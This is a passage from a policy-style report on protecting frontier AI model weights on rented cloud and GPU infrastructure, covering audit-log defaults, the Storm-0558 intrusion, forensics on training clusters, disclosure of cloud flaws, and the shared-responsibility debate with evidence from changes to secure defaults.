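The column that applies to a dedicated cluster depends on the software it runs, but a lab that ran the site's management network would also have the BMC records.

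On bare metal, a lab can record every login and file access, but an intruder with root access can alter those records unless the lab immediately sends them to another system. The provider's records on a managed platform are much harder for an intruder to alter, but the lab can see only the ones the provider makes available.

Google Cloud always records changes to a customer's configuration, and customers can't turn that log off, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. It keeps the entries for 400 days. CoreWeave gives its managed Kubernetes customers a dashboard of cluster events, according to its *Kubernetes Audit Logs*. It keeps records of those events for three months but platform and application logs for only seven days, according to its *Backfill historical logs with LogCLI*. A lab that wants to keep logs for longer has to export them before they expire.

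Once a provider delivers a log, the customer may have to protect it. Under *Shared responsibilities*, Akamai, a content delivery and cloud company, produces audit logs and sends them to the customer's chosen destination, where the customer has to restrict access to them. An intruder who controlled the customer's storage could delete the log after copying the model's weights, so a lab should send its logs to an account that the cluster's administrators can't change.

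Customers rarely see BMC or fabric records. Providers have a good reason to withhold some of them, because records from shared equipment also cover other tenants. That reason is much weaker for a dedicated cluster. A lab that rents one could ask for a contract that requires the provider to deliver these records by a set deadline after an incident.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email stored in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel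 of government officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

When somebody logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key, so other services can check that it is genuine. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys and could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old.

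The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too, so the group could read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Both failures were Microsoft's, and the attack didn't depend on any customer's mistake.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the breach first. It paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security team had used this log to write a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. It had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took another ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens.

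The cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced the theft, except for the forged token, and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim with the right licence would therefore have had this evidence, but few if any of the other victims had bought that licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard that few organisations studied this very large log in detail, so making it free would have solved only part of the problem.

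The Commerce Department had to investigate without the log. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that intruders had taken data two days earlier. Audit logs that Microsoft provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft turned on the premium logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity, and Microsoft had never collected the older entries. Some of what Microsoft knew came from its internal logs, and it shared only part of its data with the department. Commerce couldn't fully assess what it had lost.

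Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty because the British victims lacked the premium log too. It also spent the first two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from the devices.

Microsoft lacked evidence too. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key but had no logs that could settle the question. In September 2023, it published an explanation in which the key had leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but didn't correct its public account until 12 March 2024. For six months, customers judging whether to trust Microsoft's cloud thought it had found and fixed the flaw that exposed the key.

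The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers these logs at no extra charge for at least six months. It also recommended that providers record every access to their signing keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. For a key created in 2016 and cancelled in 2023, that would mean about nine years of records.

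The Board's report said that Microsoft had "until recently" offered detailed logs as part of a paid package, and it called on other providers to end the practice. Customers still have to analyse the logs themselves or pay someone to do it.

Storm-0558 stole email, and Microsoft was confident that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online. But the key the group used to forge tokens could also have given it access to other applications that accepted tokens signed with that key. OpenAI's research clusters also relied on Microsoft's identity service, though that doesn't mean this key would have worked there. If a forged token got past a lab's own approval system, the storage log might be the lab's only record of the theft.

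### Whether a checkpoint read appears in default logs

Suppose a thief uses a valid credential to copy a 2 TB set of weights from the object storage where a lab keeps its checkpoints. Under the default logging settings, neither Amazon's nor Google's audit logs will record the reads.

AWS and Google Cloud both log changes to a customer's resources separately from operations on the data inside them. AWS calls these operations data events, and they include reading, writing and deleting a stored file. AWS's *Logging data events* confirms that its logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record them by default. Google Cloud's equivalent records, called Data Access logs, are also off by default for file storage, according to *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. The default logs would show someone creating a storage bucket or changing who may read it, but not someone reading every checkpoint in it.

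CoreWeave's responsibility statement does not assign this logging to anyone, but in practice the customer has to ask for it. CoreWeave's *Audit logging* (October 2026) describes the feature as in limited availability. To turn it on, the customer contacts support, gives CoreWeave's logging account permission to write to a new bucket, waits for CoreWeave to enable the feature and then chooses what to record.

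| Provider | Reads recorded by default | Charge for recording them | How long the records last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | As long as the customer stores them |
| Google Cloud | No | $0.50 per GiB of logs after the first 50 GiB a month | 30 days by default; customer can choose 1 to 3,650 |
| CoreWeave | No | Storage only | As long as the customer stores them |

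AWS also offers a free 90-day history, which it says never includes data events. A customer might mistake this history for a complete record.

The providers explain these defaults by log volume. Google Cloud says Data Access logs can be quite large, and AWS notes that data events are often high-volume. This makes sense for a service that reads millions of small files, such as a website's images, but it applies less to a checkpoint store, which holds fewer, larger files.

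For example, suppose a lab divides each 14 TB checkpoint into 140,000 files of 100 MB. If the run fails eight times a day and loads a full checkpoint each time, it reads about 1.1 million files a day. At AWS's price, recording those reads would cost about $1.12 a day. MLCommons recommends 155 checkpoints a day for 16,000 accelerators, and recording the writes at that rate would add about $22 a day. Both together would cost less than an hour's rent for the GPU server that an intruder started in the 2025 AWS break-in.

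On Google Cloud, if each log entry took 2 KB, the reads would produce about 63 GiB of logs a month. The first 50 GiB are free, so Google Cloud would charge about $6 a month for a project used only for checkpoints. The lab could also log activity only in its most sensitive buckets. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends data-event logging for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, so a lab on AWS that left it off for its checkpoints would save very little and ignore its provider's advice.

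Even with the log on, the theft could be hard to spot, because copying 2 TB in 100 MB files takes 20,000 reads, under 2% of the day's legitimate total. A lab would need something like the State Department's rule. The lab's rule could raise an alert when any account other than the training job's reads a checkpoint, when a read comes from outside the cluster, or when the training job loads a checkpoint without having restarted.

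Log delays also affect whether a customer can stop a theft. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection needs about 27 minutes to copy 2 TB. CoreWeave bundles its log entries at least every 15 minutes, so a fast alert might interrupt the transfer. AWS customers can use separate S3 server access logs, but AWS can take a few hours to deliver them and doesn't guarantee that they are complete. These logs could help a customer reconstruct a fast theft, but they would arrive too late to stop it.

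The logs could have gaps that the lab doesn't notice until it investigates. If a CoreWeave customer turns on data logging for its whole organisation, the setting covers only new buckets, so an existing checkpoint bucket stays unlogged until someone enables logging for it separately. Google Cloud doesn't record access to public files. For some downloads through a web browser, it removes the user's email and internet address from the log entry, so the lab would know that someone had taken the file but not who.

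Storage logs also cover only one way to steal a checkpoint. An intruder on a training server could copy the weights from memory or a local drive without sending the storage service a request. On AWS, a thief could also use a dedicated interface to read a snapshot, or saved copy, of a network disk. AWS classes these reads as data events, so the default log omits them too.

### Collecting evidence on a GPU cluster

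Providers have good reason to wipe servers between customers, but wiping can destroy evidence of a breach. If a lab returns a server before discovering a theft, the wipe may remove the intruder's files, altered software and local logs. IBM's response to Cloudborne included erasing the BMC's logs between customers, which protected the previous customer's privacy. A provider could protect privacy and still preserve this evidence by copying the logs to a protected archive before erasing them.

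Machines can also disappear during a rental. EKS Auto Mode replaces every node within 21 days, and labs replace failed servers throughout a run. A lab therefore has to send logs off each machine continuously. It should also record which physical server ran each part of the job, because an investigator who has the serial number of a compromised server needs to know what that server had in memory.

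Investigators can learn less from the network than they could in an ordinary data centre. Training clusters commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which speeds up training by letting a network card move data in and out of memory without the server's main processor handling each message. As a result, security software on the host may not capture the contents of those transfers. Traffic counts from a DPU or switch can show that two machines exchanged an unusual amount of data, but not whether the data included weights.

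The Foundation for American Innovation found that inspecting traffic inside the fabric is largely impractical. Storing it all for later isn't realistic either, because a single 400-gigabit link running at full speed carries 50 GB a second, or more than 4,000 TB a day. The most useful network evidence is probably at the edge of the cluster, where traffic volumes are far smaller and stolen data has to exit.

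Preserving evidence from memory may require stopping the training run. In the 2025 AWS break-in, the intruder's GPU server cost $32.77 an hour. At that price, leaving 2,000 servers idle for a day would cost almost $1.6 million. A large lab would pay different prices, but it would also lose a day of training. It therefore has a strong incentive to restart the machines and resume training, which would erase their memory.

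A less disruptive option is to wait until the training run next fails, then replace the suspect servers with spares. The run loses little extra time, and investigators can examine the removed machines. But the intruder may stay active until then, or may already have moved to servers that nobody suspects. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre faced a similar choice during the Storm-0558 investigation, between shutting down the compromised environment and leaving it running to learn more. If an intruder may be copying a lab's weights out of the cluster, the lab could first cut the cluster's outside connections, which would stop the transfer while preserving the contents of memory.

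### Flaws that providers fix without telling customers

A customer has to know that something may have gone wrong before it can start an investigation. A cloud provider can fix its own service without anyone outside noticing, whereas a manufacturer that fixes software installed by customers has to tell them so that they can update.

The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, found in March that cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws that require no action from customers. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that providers disclose all such flaws through CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. These would include flaws like the one in Microsoft's token checks.

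In 2024, Microsoft and Google both announced that they would publish CVE entries for critical flaws in their cloud services. Google's entry for the flaw in Vertex AI Experiments shows that customers do learn of some flaws that need no action from them. But the commitments cover only critical flaws, and each provider judges severity for itself. IBM rated Cloudborne as low severity, while the researchers who found it rated it critical. A flaw whose severity is disputed in this way could therefore go without a CVE entry.

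A cloud flaw without a CVE number also can't be added to CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. If attackers exploit such a flaw, CISA can't use the list to warn anyone.

Providers have a reasonable argument for publishing less. Vulnerability records mainly help people decide what to patch, and a record that requires no action gives security teams more to read. The public system is already struggling. CVE submissions rose 32% in 2024, and the US government's vulnerability database had a growing backlog. A detailed description could also help attackers find the same mistake at another provider that hasn't fixed it.

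However, repairing a flaw doesn't undo a theft that happened before the repair. Customers need to know when the flaw existed and which records would show its use, so that they can check their own logs. They need this information before those logs are deleted. Google took 41 days to finish fixing the Vertex AI upload flaw after researchers reported it. A customer that kept logs for 30 days and learned of the flaw only when the fix was finished would have had no logs left from before the report.

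Providers also pay outside researchers who report flaws. The Atlantic Council cites Google's figure of $3,574,399 awarded through its cloud programme over a year. Such payments encourage people to look for flaws, but the programmes are voluntary and providers don't have to publish the findings. There is also no systematic way to check whether a flaw at one provider exists at others, although different clouds often use the same open-source software. A public database backed by Wiz collects known cloud flaws, but providers aren't obliged to contribute.

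The Atlantic Council uses Oracle as its example of a company that can refuse to acknowledge an incident or communicate openly with customers when no policy requires it to. It dates the incident to May 2025, but links to a TechCrunch article from 31 March about criticism of Oracle's handling of separate security incidents. The Atlantic Council spends only one sentence on the case and doesn't quote Oracle's statements, so it is much weaker evidence than the Board's review of Microsoft. The general point is still sound, because if a provider denies a breach in a layer that only it can see, a customer usually has no records to check the denial against.

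The Board could examine Microsoft's account in detail because Microsoft cooperated fully. Even then, Microsoft issued a public correction only after repeated questions from the Board. The US government dissolved the Board in early 2025. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to re-establish it with the staff and legal power to demand evidence, which would matter most when a provider did not cooperate.

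## Shared fate, secure defaults and the case against shared responsibility

Critics of the shared-responsibility model mostly accept that a cloud provider and its customer both have security work to do, but object to how providers divide it. Some of their objections apply to every cloud customer, while others are much weaker when the customer is a frontier lab.

### Four objections

One objection to shared responsibility is that it assigns tasks by contract rather than by ability. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy aimed to move liability for insecure software from users to vendors able to prevent the harm. Snowflake praised this aim in the blog post that announced its own shared-responsibility model. Yet when thieves used stolen passwords on its customers' accounts about a year later, customers were still responsible for turning on a second login factor.

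A related objection is that the shared responsibility model turns a provider's design choices into its customers' mistakes. *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model* (Trent, 2026) points out that providers design the same customer settings they decline responsibility for. Those settings change constantly, and many are permissive by default. After a breach, the provider can truthfully say that its service behaved as configured, and the customer can answer, also truthfully, that ordinary work led to the insecure configuration. Senator Wyden made a similar point about the Capital One breach. Under Gartner's forecast that 99% of cloud security failures would be the customer's fault, all such cases count against the customer.

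The model can also leave tasks without an owner. Google Cloud acknowledges that responsibilities during an incident "aren't easily defined", and that a customer who combines several kinds of service has to work out how their controls overlap. Godfrey, an interviewee in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, thinks the model's boundaries are too rigid and that this creates security gaps. On GPU clouds, the tasks left without an owner include restoring firmware between customers and logging who reads a checkpoint. This objection is the easiest to answer, because a provider can add a missing task to its list without abandoning the model.

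Finally, providers may have little reason to fix unsafe defaults. Trent argues that they earn more when customers adopt services quickly, and every compulsory security step slows adoption. A restriction that breaks a customer's system also generates support requests and makes a competitor look easier to use. Providers' terms limit their liability for settings that customers control, and much of the harm from a breach falls on people who never signed the contract, such as those whose data is stolen. Trent acknowledges that providers have invested in safer defaults anyway, as Microsoft has through its Secure Future Initiative.

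### CISA's pledge

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, promotes "secure by design", the idea that manufacturers should build protection into their products instead of leaving customers to add it. Companies that sign its voluntary pledge promise measurable action in seven areas, which Snowflake lists as:

- multi-factor authentication
- default passwords
- reducing entire classes of vulnerability
- security patches
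- a policy for receiving reports of flaws
- CVE records
- evidence of intrusions

The third area is closest to the critics' argument, because it involves the manufacturer removing a type of mistake for everybody. The last area covers logs like those that many Storm-0558 victims lacked. But the list doesn't include access by a provider's staff or the restoration of firmware between tenants, two of the main concerns on rented bare metal.

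Snowflake signed the pledge in late July 2024, about two months after the thefts from its customers became public. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it later presented its decision to block password-only logins as part of that commitment. The thefts were probably the main reason for the decision, since Snowflake had already said in June that it planned to require stronger protection, but the pledge may have helped.

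### Reasons to keep the division

A provider often can't tell whether a setting is a mistake. For example, a lab that releases an open model wants anyone to be able to download the weights, while a lab with a secret model wants to keep them private. Both might store their weights in the same kind of bucket, and only the lab knows whether it meant the bucket to be public. Trent accepts this argument and adds that a provider can't know each customer's likely attackers or business processes.

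Customers also want control. Some frontier labs even want direct control of firmware, according to Lambda. Strict settings can also break things. AWS lets customers enforce the newer version of its metadata service, which gives credentials to programs on a rented machine. Once they do, a new machine configured to allow the old version won't start, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. If that machine was meant to replace a failed server in a training run, the run could stall.

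A third defence is that customers would have less reason to avoid mistakes if the provider had to pay for all of them. Trent expects that unlimited liability would also raise prices and slow the release of new features. But sharing a task can also make both sides less careful. If the lab and the provider each believe the other reviews who has access to the checkpoint store, neither may do it. NIST warns of the same problem with hybrid controls.

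These are good reasons to have a clear division, but they don't show that today's division is in the right place. An equally clear division would make the provider responsible for choosing safe initial settings and leave the customer responsible for any setting it deliberately changes.

### What shared fate commits Google to

Google Cloud's alternative to shared responsibility is "shared fate". In its post *It’s time for ‘shared responsibility’ to evolve. Here’s why*, the company argues that the old model made sense in the early days of cloud computing but now needs to become more of a partnership. Under shared fate, Google Cloud offers four main kinds of help.

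| Help | What Google provides | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure blueprints | Code that sets up a system with Google's recommended settings already on | Choose a suitable blueprint, deploy it and maintain its own changes |
| Guardrails | Policies that can apply to every project in an organisation | Decide which policies to turn on and which exceptions to allow |
| Insurance | A tool that assesses the customer's security, for use in applying for a policy | Buy the insurance from Munich Re or Allianz |
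| Incidents | Products that detect threats and can resolve many of them | Use those products and investigate its own side |

The blueprints are the most substantial part. Google's security teams write many of them and update them regularly, and outside testing groups attest to them. One blueprint covers the basic structure of a company's cloud accounts, and another covers a data warehouse. A team that starts from a good blueprint avoids dozens of decisions it might get wrong.

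The guardrails can be equally useful. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) describes one policy that prevents anyone in the organisation from making a storage bucket public and another that stops developers from creating long-lived keys. But a guardrail that the customer has to find and turn on has the same weakness as any other optional setting.

If a customer suffers a breach, the insurer pays the claim and Google loses nothing directly, even though the insurance is the most literal test of "shared fate". Google says the programme is still in preview. Google Cloud also says that many incidents require close collaboration with the provider, but it doesn't give a response time or list the records it would hand over.

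Google therefore promises customers more help but doesn't take over their duties, and customers always remain responsible for their data and access policies. The security company Intruder calls shared fate "just an assertion" that Google intends to take security seriously. That description is too dismissive of the blueprints, but it is fair about what a customer could enforce.

Google's own defaults haven't always matched the idea either. In 2024, Datadog found that 33% of virtual machines on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions through a default account, down from 37% a year earlier. Of all the machines, 13% could edit the surrounding project and another 20% could read all its file storage. If a lab kept checkpoints in such a project, an attacker who compromised any of those machines could steal them. Google offers a policy that stops these permissions from being granted automatically,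 but Datadog was still advising customers to turn it on.

Snowflake has adopted a similar idea under the name "shared destiny", with safer login defaults and more monitoring. Its announcement ends with a warning not to rely on its forward-looking statements. Listed companies routinely add such warnings, but this one shows that a blog post does not bind a company as a contract does. AWS, by contrast, says it wrote its limits on staff access into its service terms.

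### Measuring the effect of a default

If design choices cause many customer mistakes, changing a default should reduce those mistakes even if customers' skills don't improve. Three changes by Amazon and Snowflake serve as natural experiments, because outsiders can compare behaviour before and after each one. They are less reliable than controlled trials because the companies made other improvements at the same time and customers were already becoming more careful.

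Datadog's other measurements give a rough idea of that background improvement. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AWS organisations whose staff log in only through single sign-on rose from 55% to 63%. The share that used only temporary credentials to deploy software from GitHub, a code-hosting service, rose from 37% to 54%. Customers have to set up both practices themselves, so improvements of four to nine percentage points a year can happen without a new default. However, these figures count organisations, while the ones below mostly count machines or buckets.

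### Amazon's metadata service

In November 2019, a few months after the Capital One breach became public, Amazon released IMDSv2, a second version of the metadata service from which the intruder had obtained credentials. A program must now open a session before it can request data, which most forged requests can't do. The old version stayed available, so IMDSv2 fully protected a machine only if the customer turned the old version off.

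AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) describes how Amazon changed the default in stages. In March 2023, Amazon released a version of its Linux system that used only IMDSv2 by default. That November, it did the same for machines started through the quick option in its web console. AWS (2024) then let customers make IMDSv2 the default for a whole account, one region at a time. From mid-2024, newly released types of machine were to use only IMDSv2 unless the customer turned the old version back on.

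Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that 93% of machines didn't enforce the new version in September 2022. Later Datadog studies show how that share has changed.

| Year | Machines that enforced IMDSv2 | Main changes since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | None; customers had to turn it on |
| 2023 | 21% | Setting for machine images; new Amazon Linux |
| 2024 | 32% | Web console; account-wide option; new machine types |
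| 2025 | About 50% | More machines started under the newer defaults |

This rise is faster than the background improvement. The difference between old and new machines is even stronger evidence that defaults contributed. According to Datadog, 42% of machines started in the previous two weeks enforced the new version in September 2024, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Customers' growing awareness could explain part of the difference, since people can apply what they learn more easily to new machines than to old ones.

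The 42% also means most new machines still accepted the old version nearly five years after its replacement came out. Amazon's mid-2024 default covered only machine types released from then on, so customers renting older types could keep the old behaviour. A lab that rents Amazon's latest GPU servers should get the safer default automatically.

Fear of breaking software doesn't fully explain the delay. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. The other 38%, more than half of the machines that still accepted the old version, could probably have switched without anyone noticing. Amazon could see this usage as well as Datadog could, so it could have offered to switch those machines first.

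Enforcing IMDSv2 protects only against certain kinds of attack, because a program already running on the machine can open a session and request credentials normally. Datadog notes that the new Amazon Linux lets containers reach the metadata service by default. On a training cluster, a malicious package inside a container might therefore get the machine's credentials even with IMDSv2 enforced. Datadog's figures measure a setting, so they don't show how many thefts the change prevented.

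### Public storage buckets

In 2023, Amazon began blocking public access by default on new storage buckets that customers create with code or command-line tools, which is how a large engineering team would normally create them. Amazon had offered the block since 2018 and had already made it the default in the web console. New buckets had always been private, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, but the block guards against later mistakes, when somebody changes the permissions and accidentally opens a bucket to the internet.

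Amazon announced the change on 13 December 2022 and began applying it on 5 April 2023. AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that the change covered new buckets in every region. Amazon also turned off an older permission system for new buckets at the same time. Customers can still make a bucket public, but they must first remove the block on public access, which requires a separate permission.

According to Datadog, the share of buckets with a public access block rose from 73% to 79% between 2023 and 2024, but the share that were actually public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Coverage therefore rose no faster than the background improvement. The 2023 figures come from a study published that November, about seven months after Amazon's change, so the comparison may miss the change's first effects.

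Changing the default for new buckets probably had a small effect, because existing buckets kept their settings, including sensitive ones that were already public, and many public buckets are public on purpose. The security company Tenable scanned cloud storage between October 2024 and March 2025 and found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to CIO Dive. If Datadog's and Tenable's figures applied to the same buckets, about one bucket in 700 would be both public and sensitive.

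Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023 for new storage accounts on Azure. The share of Azure's storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, even though only 42% were in accounts that blocked public access. The effect looks much larger than at Amazon, and the comparison is cleaner because the earlier figure dates from around the time of the change. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", which its Azure figures support better than its Amazon figures do. By 2025, growth in the use of these blocks was levelling off, according to Tafani-Dereeper.

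### Snowflake's second factor

Snowflake went further than changing a default and decided to stop customers from choosing password-only logins. In July 2024, it began letting administrators require a second login factor for everyone in their account. In December, it announced that it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the final stage to August 2026 and then to October 2026, after customers said the original timetable was too complicated. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* lists the current stages.

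| Date | New requirement |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Second factor by default for people in newly created accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Second factor for anyone who uses a password on Snowflake's web interface |
| May to July 2026 | Second factor for new users on every tool; no new automated users with passwords |
| August to October 2026 | Second factor for everyone with a password; no passwords for automated users |

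The web interface stage left a significant gap because existing users could still connect through other software, such as business analytics tools, with only a password. A thief with one of those passwords could presumably have done the same until the final stage, more than two years after the original thefts. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which customers can use to share data with outsiders. Customers that need longer can apply for an extension, according to Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub*.

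Reluctance was only part of the reason for the delay. Most logins to Snowflake come from programs, which can't approve a prompt on a phone, so Snowflake had to build alternatives for them, including temporary credentials from the cloud where a program runs. Snowflake told Cybersecurity Dive that customers typically need up to a year to move to stronger login methods.

Outsiders can't measure the effect of the change. Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used a second factor beforehand, and its *What's New in Security* later reported a "significant increase" without a number. Even a fall in thefts would be hard to attribute to the second factor, because Snowflake also began requiring longer passwords, disabling leaked ones and blocking known malicious internet addresses, and the last two measures would have helped against the same attack.

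The case does show why a requirement can achieve more than a default. Amazon's changes mostly did not affect existing machines and buckets, while Snowflake's final stage covered users who had logged in with only a password for years. The requirement also took longer and needed customers' cooperation.

Amazon and Snowflake both fixed their defaults, which weakens the objection that providers have no reason to do so. But Amazon took more than four years to extend its fix to new machine types, and Snowflake acted after a wave of thefts. Bad publicity seems to have motivated them more than the wish to protect customers.

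### How far the objections apply to a frontier lab

The complaint about confusing settings is weaker for a frontier lab than for a small company with no cloud specialist, because the lab has security engineers who can review a provider's settings and replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both set their clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

Defaults can still leave a lab exposed outside its main cluster, for instance when a researcher sets up a smaller one for a side project. In 2024, Datadog found that the control interface was reachable from the internet on almost half of Amazon's managed Kubernetes clusters, 41% of Microsoft's and two-thirds of Google's. More than a quarter of Amazon's clusters had no audit logs, which are off by default, and about 10% gave their machines dangerously broad permissions, such as access to every storage bucket. One of these weaknesses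 in a side project could expose the main model if the project shared an account with the checkpoint store.

Bargaining power also weakens the objection about incentives. A lab that rents thousands of servers can ask a provider to change a setting for that lab alone, without waiting for a new default. A neocloud with few large customers has good reason to agree. The lab has less bargaining power when GPUs are scarce and it needs them quickly, and a start-up or university on standard terms may have none.

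Skill and money help a lab less with tasks that only the provider can perform. Even an excellent security team can't inspect a BMC it has no access to, or review a log of staff access that the provider doesn't share. The objection about ability therefore remains strong for firmware, the management network and the provider's employees. The same reasoning supports the provider in leaving other tasks to the lab. For example, a provider can't tell whether a researcher should have access to a certain checkpoint, so the lab should decide.

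A negotiated contract can assign the tasks that standard terms omit, but only if the lab knows to ask about them. Lawyers may notice a missing liability clause more readily than a missing rule on who restores DPU firmware.

### One case assigned by ability

Suppose a lab is halfway through a training run on 2,000 bare-metal servers when the manufacturer announces a serious flaw in the servers' BMC firmware. Typical terms make the provider responsible for the update but don't settle when the run should stop, how the lab will know the update is finished, or who pays if a thief exploits the flaw first.

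SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) proposes four questions for dividing accountability when AI agents act on a company's behalf. They concern each party's powers, the ability to halt an action, the evidence of what happened and the cost of any harm. The same questions can be used to divide accountability for a firmware flaw.

| Task | Assigned to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write and sign the update | Manufacturer | It has the source code and the signing key |
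| Restrict the BMC network until the update is ready | Provider | It controls that network |
| Choose when to pause the run | Lab | It knows the cost of stopping and when it last saved a checkpoint |
| Install the update | Provider | It can reach every BMC |
| Prove that each server has the update | Provider, with checks by an inspector the lab accepts | The lab's own startup checks don't cover the BMC |
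| Look for misuse of the weights | Lab, using BMC logs from the provider | It knows which access was legitimate |

The contract could then set deadlines for these tasks. The provider might have one day to warn the lab, and the lab might have a week to offer an hour's pause. At the price AWS charged for a GPU server in the 2025 break-in, stopping 2,000 servers for an hour would cost about $66,000. The lab would accept the risk from the delay if it refused to pause, and the provider would accept that risk if it wasn't ready to use the hour the lab offered.

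Liability for a stolen model is harder to assign by ability, because the company best able to install an update may not be able to pay for the loss. A single claim could bankrupt a small neocloud, and a larger provider would probably insist on a limit to its liability. The two sides might also never find out whether the thief used the BMC flaw or a stolen password. A fixed payment for each missed deadline, due even if no theft follows, would avoid that dispute because both sides can measure a delay.
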